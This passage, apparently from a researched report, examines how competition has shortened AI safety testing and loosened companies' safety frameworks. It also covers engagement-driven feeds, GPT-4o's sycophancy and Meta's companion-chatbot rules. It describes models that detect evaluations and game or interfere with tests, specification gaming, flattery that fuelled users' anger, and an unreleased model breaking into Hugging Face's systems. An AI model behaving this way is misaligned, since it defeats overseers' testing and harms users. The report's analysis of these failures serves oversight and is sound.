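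Fortune (2024) noted that the announcement came a day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the same Journal report, OpenAI's executives wanted to launch first and draw attention away from Google. Florida goes further in its 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the state alleges the company moved the launch forward to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The state's claims are allegations, not findings, and the Journal's sources were unnamed. Still, several accounts give the same motive for the date, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. How much longer OpenAI would have tested without Google's conference is unknown. OpenAI was also using the framework on a major launch for the first time, which might have gone badly on any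 schedule.

At the conference that week, Google began showing AI-written summaries above search results to everyone in the United States, and within days one had recommended putting glue on pizza. Google said that millions of people making unusual searches had exposed faults its tests had missed, and it restricted the summaries. *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (Axios, 2024) treated both this and Microsoft's late decision to delay its Recall feature over privacy and security as the result of known flaws. If a company already knows about a fault and launches anyway, more testing does little good.

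A company can also skip its committee altogether. At the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI in 2026, jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she said Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the joint safety board's review. Musk's lawyer claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without such a review. According to Piedmont Exedra, he asked a paid expert to assume this, so the expert's answer does not confirm it. Murati testified under oath, but in the published accounts she describes dishonesty between executives and does not mention a rival.

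### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which used to allow months for safety tests, now allowed days. Other outlets repeated the findings, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with the next model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One current tester called the shorter schedule reckless. Some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing, according to a person who had tested it, so testers with only a week would have missed them. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble* also covers this account.

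The report also raised two technical complaints. The first was that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to see how dangerous they could become, yet its safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o, as The Decoder noted. The second was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A former technical employee quoted by Outsource Accelerator called it "bad practice" to evaluate one version of a model and release another. OpenAI does list a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions of o3-mini it tested.

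OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, that automation had made its tests faster, and that no common standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. These answers are reasonable up to a point. Testing a checkpoint does little harm if the model scores far below the level of concern and the remaining training is minor. But small changes can matter. That same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of a fault in how the model treated users, which the company had not caught before launch.

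The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change. In 2022 OpenAI had little experience of testing such a model and had to invent many of the methods, whereas o3 followed an earlier model of the same type and most of the tests already existed. Financial Times reporters, who had sources inside the testing process, attributed the shorter schedule to pressure to keep up with rivals. Competition is therefore a likely cause, although no published OpenAI document gives it as the reason. Automation would have shortened the tests somewhat anyway.

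### Late and missing system cards

System cards are easier to check than testing times, because anyone can compare a card's publication date with the model's release date. In 2025, four companies released important models and published the system card late, published one with little detail, or published none.

| Model | Public release | Documentation | What the company or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
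| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | Short model card on 16 April, 22 days later | The first release was experimental, and Google had already tested the model |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | Brief safety section in a model card; no full technical paper | Meta released the models as soon as they were ready |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Model card on 20 August, 42 days later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

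Whether Google's explanation holds depends on what counts as a release. It called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but paying subscribers could use it immediately and everybody else could within a week. In August 2025 sixty British MPs and peers signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

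Llama 4's documentation mattered more in one respect, because Meta cannot recall an open-weight model. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta had published a paper of more than 90 pages. Meta also submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to the voting site Chatbot Arena, so the high score there did not apply to the model that people could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the model on test questions. He said users noticed uneven quality because Meta had "dropped the models as soon as they were ready", before other companies had adjusted their software.

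This is all weak evidence that competition caused the gaps. New models came out almost every week that year, so some of the spring releases were bound to fall close together. A company can also finish its tests and be slow to write them up. The tuned version on Chatbot Arena is slightly stronger evidence, because a high place in that ranking is useful only for looking better than other companies' models. Once several companies had published late without losing customers, the next one had less reason to delay a launch until its test report was ready.

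### How long outside testers get

Companies often name their outside testers in a system card without giving the dates of access, which makes it hard to compare testing periods across models. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR, an outside tester, had "relatively little time" with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, less than with the earlier o1. METR tried only simple supporting software and expected that more effort would have raised the scores, so its results were a minimum estimate of o3's abilities. METR then had about four weeks with GPT-5 before the model's release in August, so testing periods have not shrunk steadily.

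Apollo Research had twelve days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second on 26 January. In Apollo's preliminary tests, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without the experiments having been done.

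Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to repair the software for testing Opus 4.6, and that a badly behaved model could in principle have interfered with its own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Companies rarely admit in their own documents that they were in a hurry, but Anthropic does not name a rival as the reason, and the shared date may be chance. Apollo's difficulty would have existed without any competitor, since nobody yet had a reliable way to test a model that recognises tests, but competition raises the risk that a company will fall behind if it waits for one.

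That problem affects more than one model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The same testing schedule that was long enough for last year's model may be too short for this year's.

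## How rivals' conduct enters a company's own safety rules

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These tests protect the public only if the company acts on the results, and several of the frameworks let the company take its rivals' conduct into account when deciding how careful to be. Companies seldom give a written reason for a hurried release, but in these frameworks they have described the influence of competitors.

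### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harms: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research that improves AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can make one without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

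OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Experts may then investigate further. If the model has reached the High capability level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it, such as training it to refuse, monitoring users or restricting access. If it has reached Critical, the safeguards must also protect the model during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what they must be.

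The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI managers. The company's leadership can reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. In both companies, the person responsible for sales can also approve the release. The staff who do the testing also matter. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

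OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, described the 2025 text as better organised than the old one but not much of a commitment, because it specified no required level of assurance.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Under the framework's adjustment clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other company's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

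These conditions constrain OpenAI somewhat, because it cannot use the clause secretly without breaking its own rule. It is not known to have used the clause. But OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger from models other companies have already released. The framework does not repeat the conditions for this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without OpenAI announcing it.

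To decide whether a model has reached High in biology, OpenAI measures the model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A rival's 2026 release therefore cannot make OpenAI's model look harmless by comparison, although it can still affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that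 OpenAI said later that month it was rewriting the framework. The announcement followed a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical and set out the required safeguards, but still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI therefore seems to have settled the requirements for its first Critical model only after discovering that it probably had one. It attributed the rewrite to its models' growing abilities, so this is not evidence that a rival's conduct changed the rules. But stricter rules can require more compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's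 new monitoring at about 20%, which a rival could avoid by not monitoring this way.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But from October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

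Anthropic replaced the pledge when it updated the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call that update the policy's most significant yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company amended in July for the fourth time, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It recommends stricter measures for everyone but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

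An appendix sets out when Anthropic must delay a model. These duties cover only models advanced enough to automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic then has to delay in two situations:

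- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

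Neither duty applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless. In the formal models, this is when a company is most tempted to cut safety. The leader's duty resembles the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model where a firm keeps a safe pace until its rival catches up, and then both race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but this leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

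OpenAI must keep its safeguards under the adjustment clause if it cannot confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot establish that its rivals are far behind or careful. However, when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger from others, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors, must approve the risk report.

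In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable. He still prefers an open change to silently breaking the promise later, and he is right, because outsiders can now see that they should not rely on Anthropic to stop alone.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also makes some of its precautions conditional on what other developers do. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote that some safeguards are much less useful to society unless they are widespread, and that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Google gave no list of conditions like OpenAI's, so it left more to its own judgement.

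Meta took rivals into account when it defined the danger. In its February 2025 framework, it promised to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack and Meta could not make it safe. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it. Under its framework of the same month, Microsoft likewise considers how much a model adds to what people can do with existing tools, including open-weight models. But Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, and it stated no exception for what rivals do.

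| Company and text | How rivals matter | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may require less of itself, under published conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Rivals' progress and precautions decide whether a duty to delay applies | Anthropic may have no duty to delay |
| Google, February 2025 | Other companies may not adopt similar measures | Google may not apply some of its own |
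| Meta, February 2025 | A rival's model may already make the same attack possible | Meta's model may not meet the definition of the danger |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools set the standard of comparison | The model may count as adding less risk |

### Three companies with linked rules

An example with invented numbers shows how such rules can affect each other. Companies A, B and C each sell a model that could help criminals attack hospital computers. Each model receives 1,000 requests for such help a year, and each company's filter blocks 90% of them. Each company's rules let it weaken its filter if a rival's is weaker, as long as its own still blocks at least 5 percentage points more.

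C then rushes out a model with a filter that blocks only 50% of the requests. A and B each respond by lowering their standard to 55%, which saves money and annoys fewer honest customers.

| | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 300 |
| C releases a weak model | 90% | 90% | 50% | 700 |
| A adjusts | 55% | 90% | 50% | 1,050 |
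| B adjusts | 55% | 55% | 50% | 1,400 |

C's release let through 400 more requests, and the two adjustments let through another 700. Each adjustment added 350, but B could call its increase smaller than A's, 33% rather than 50%, because A had already raised the total. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would still rule out both adjustments, since neither increase is small.

The result is different if criminals always choose the weakest filter. All 3,000 requests then go to C after its release, and 1,500 get through. A and B can lower their filters to block only 55% of dangerous requests without adding to the total, because the criminals are all using C. OpenAI's condition would allow this. But if C repairs its filter before A and B restore theirs, the criminals move to A and B, and 1,350 requests get through instead of the original 300. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for restoring the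 old level.

Requiring a company to stay stricter than its rival helps here. After C returns to 90%, A and B can cite only each other's weak filters. Each has to be 5 points better than the other, so if they follow the rule, they push each other back up to 90%. If the rule had required only safeguards as good as a rival's, both could have stayed at 55% indefinitely.

Linked rules can also raise standards if every company promises to match the strictest. If A improves its filter to 95%, B and C have to follow, and only 150 requests get through. If C then released a model with a weaker filter, it would break its promise, but A and B would have no excuse to lower their standards. Caution also puts A at less of a disadvantage, as in the earlier example of the three-month delay, because its rivals have to be equally cautious. But A could no longer advertise its model as safer than the others,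 so it would have less commercial reason to develop the better filter.

Anthropic has adopted a limited version of this promise. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Its stronger promise, to delay until it has caught up, applies only if every competitor at that level is careful, so C alone could release Anthropic from it by being careless.

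### Whether a lone pause would backfire

Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It argues that careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the rest. OpenAI made a related complaint in December 2026, writing in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and that its pause in September had carried "a real competitive cost".

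Critics answer that every company can say this, and that all but the least careful can truthfully point to a rival that is worse. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google, and they added another competitor to the race.

The formal models support part of the companies' argument, since most of the danger from rivals remains when one company pauses alone. But the careful company's losses depend on how long it pauses. A company that waits indefinitely may lose its customers and researchers, while one that waits six weeks, as Anthropic later did before training its next model, probably keeps nearly all of them. The old pledge set no limit on the length of a pause, so Anthropic's argument is stronger against that pledge than against pauses in general. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge until that situation arose,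 especially as the footnote already provided for a careless rival.

The critics' answer is also limited, because an argument can be correct for every company that makes it. In the two-firm model, each firm earned more by racing, whatever its rival did. In that case the argument supports a common rule, and a company that believes the argument should be willing to accept one. OpenAI has asked for shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

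### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on this promise. The closest event was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and, according to press reports, approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined. The approach arose from a crisis over who should run OpenAI, and the reports did not say the board was applying the charter.

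The promise is hard to trigger because OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. To apply it, OpenAI would have to tell its investors that another company was ahead and could be trusted. Its leaders have often justified their work by doubting that about Google. OpenAI's website still linked to the charter in November 2026, but the December statement calls for a competition in which "many companies can succeed", which is hard to reconcile with one company stopping to help another finish first.

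### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades nine companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

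| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in December 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | No |
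| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | D | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | not graded | F | No |

Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI would have kept its C+ if it had scored 0.02 points higher. The four companies that did not answer the survey also have the four lowest scores, so the index may partly measure how much a company discloses. Companies with poor practices may also be less willing to answer, and the published grades are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

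The experts' opinions also affect the scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel included several researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute's publications also differ on one result. The scorecard lists D+ as the best grade for preventing existential disasters, while the web page states only that no company exceeded C-.

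The panel recommended that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It also told both companies to bring their positions on public policy into line with their stated commitments. Those positions are a useful test of the companies' argument about pausing alone, because a company that cannot stop alone has good reason to support rules that would stop everyone.

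Its main finding about competition was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone as their systems approached danger thresholds, and that some had made those pledges depend on competitors. In Anthropic's case, anyone can check this without relying on the panel's opinions by comparing the old policy with the new one. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The published rules do not go that far. OpenAI still requires safeguards stricter than those of the rival it cites, and Anthropic still has to explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. But each company judges for itself whether it has met these requirements.

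## How competition for users' time shapes what systems learn

A company can test a model for months, keep every promise in its safety framework and still harm people if it trains the model towards a goal that works against them. The company picks a measure of success, such as time spent or return visits, and trains the model to raise it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises that measure, whether or not anyone intended it. If that behaviour also draws users away from rivals, the rivals have to copy it or accept a smaller audience.

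### How a feed decides what to show

A social network has far more posts for each user than the user has time to read. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it. The company assigns points to each action. The software multiplies each action's points by its probability, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

If a system rewards posts for drawing comments, and quarrels draw comments, it will promote quarrels even though no engineer told it to. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this specification gaming, in which a system maximises its objective in a way that satisfies its instructions but violates the intention behind them. Changing the measure often creates a new problem. In 2012 YouTube stopped rewarding clicks, which had encouraged misleading titles, and started rewarding watch time,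 which favoured anything that kept people watching.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos that people watched passively. Comments and shares had been falling, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal used internal documents to report how the new measure scored interactions. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were.

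Suppose a system ranks posts by score, with a like worth 1 point and a long comment worth 30. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it, so the photo scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30, or 0.5. A political post has only a 5% chance of a like but a 4% chance of a long comment, because it makes people want to argue. It scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 30, or 1.25, and appears above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

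Facebook's own researchers found this pattern on a large scale. According to the Journal, they told managers that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe complained to Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacks on opponents, and one Polish party's staff estimated that their posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists proposed changes to the formula. Zuckerberg accepted some for political and health posts in 2020 but was reluctant to extend them if that would mean many fewer interactions. Facebook told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

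The Facebook case is good evidence that a measure can cause unintended harm, but weaker evidence that competition was responsible. Facebook had no rival social network of similar size in 2018, and a monopolist would also worry if people used its product less. Zuckerberg even told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%.

### The response to TikTok

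Competition had a clearer effect in 2020. TikTok fills the screen with one short video after another and chooses them mainly by what the viewer has watched before, so a new user doesn't need friends on the app. Facebook (now Meta) launched its imitation, Instagram Reels, that August, and YouTube began testing Shorts in India in September.

In February 2022 Meta reported the first quarterly fall in Facebook's daily users, and Mark Zuckerberg named TikTok as a competitor. Meta lost more than $230 billion in market value in a day. Zuckerberg told investors that Reels earned less than the older feed for the same amount of viewing, but that Meta would promote it anyway. When Instagram users protested that July about videos from strangers, the company temporarily showed fewer of them. Zuckerberg still expected the share of recommended posts in people's feeds to more than double by the end of 2023.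 In April 2023 he said that AI recommendations had raised time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since Reels launched. Without a rival, Meta would have had little reason to replace a profitable format with a less profitable one that many users said they disliked.

A 2020 experiment suggests that a company that gives up personalised ranking may lose users' time to its rivals. University researchers working with Meta switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the US election. These users spent much less time on the apps. Among the Instagram users whose phones the researchers could track, some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube instead. The chronological feed made no measurable difference to users' political attitudes, but it showed them more posts from untrustworthy sources.

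### What the 2026 trials decided

Thousands of families, schools and governments in the United States have sued social-media companies for allegedly designing their apps to addict children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of these cases to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said that using YouTube and Instagram from an early age had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%.

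The verdict concerned how the apps were built, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. US law protects companies from liability for what users post, so jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched Shorts for an average of one minute a day since the feature launched. The case therefore provides little evidence about the companies' imitation of TikTok or about what a ranking model learns to select.

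A judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported, and both companies have appealed. The second Los Angeles trial ended before any evidence was presented, because Meta settled with the two teenage plaintiffs in October and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled in November. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that the first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies. Settling saves legal costs and keeps internal documents and executives' testimony out of court, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes, so the public learns less about what the companies knew.

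In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March for violating state laws on child exploitation. A judge there imposed a $25 billion penalty in October, but it concerned data privacy and hate speech, not addiction, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The science also remains unsettled. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but it found evidence of harm to some adolescents.

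### A settlement that depends on rivals

In August 2026, days into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta reached its largest settlement, with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories. It admitted no wrongdoing. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payments at about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus $5.3 billion if TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and each pay a matching sum. The guaranteed payments average about $1.3 billion a year, well under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

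The restrictions on teenagers also depend partly on rivals. The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) gives the details:

| Default for teenagers | Meta alone | If rivals accept equivalent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Meta's apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

Meta justified this by writing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". If so, limiting one company protects teenagers less than limiting all of them, and the restricted company loses teenagers' attention to its competitors. But Meta also benefits if its competitors have to spend billions of dollars and show fewer advertisements, so it has a financial interest in making this argument. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*,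 found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its competitors.

YouTube refused to join Meta's settlement. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, called YouTube "a very different platform" with its own safeguards, according to Yeni Şafak's *YouTube CEO rejects Meta's multistate child safety settlement*. TikTok refused to run Meta's advertisement urging it to join, according to Punto Informatico's *Dipendenza dai social media*, but in September it settled with Alabama on similar terms, including a two-hour limit and a block from midnight. Keller reports that Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok.

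The settlement barely changes the training goal, and Meta can still train its systems to hold a teenager's attention for as much of the two hours as possible. According to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*, Meta may keep personalised recommendations and targeted advertising, although teenagers can choose a chronological feed. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) add in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the settlement doesn't prohibit infinite scroll. An independent auditor will check compliance, but the public will probably not see the reports.

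### How user ratings taught GPT-4o to flatter

Chatbots can learn to please people in a similar way. After pretraining, OpenAI has a model write replies to many prompts, scores each reply with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. An update to GPT-4o, which reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

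People tend to reward agreement as well as accuracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI gave much the same explanation. It believed that adding user ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

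The updated model praised users excessively, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. The model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April. The restoration took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy in future and to treat such faults as a reason to block a launch.

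More testing time might not have helped, because the deciding test measured the same thing as the faulty reward. Users liked being flattered, so their approval counted in the model's favour in both training and testing.

OpenAI's account does not mention competitors. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the flattering version had been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. It also reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff that October. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI's managers saw a safer personality as a possible disadvantage against rivals, though it doesn't prove that rivalry caused the April update.

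Users' reactions gave companies some reason to keep their models flattering. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored paying customers' access to the old model within days.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

In 2025, Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues tested how eleven models responded to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone.

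The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read invented disputes and imagined themselves as the person at fault. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a chatbot that took their side or one that did not. After the live conversation, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imagined disputes, at 62% and 28%.

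Participants still preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again, and some described it as objective. The study measured intentions after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether people actually apologised less or came back more often. But a company that trained on those ratings would reward the chatbot that left people less willing to reconcile.

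In 2025, Steve Rathje and his colleagues found a similar preference in three experiments, most of them about politics, with 3,285 people. Flattering chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed made them less so. Participants enjoyed the flattering chatbots more and considered the disagreeing ones biased. Users therefore can't be relied on to notice flattery and switch to a better product.

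### Companion chatbots and children

Some companies sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners, so their customers come largely for longer conversations. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what its chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. The rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about those passages, Meta removed them and said they were mistakes that contradicted its policies.

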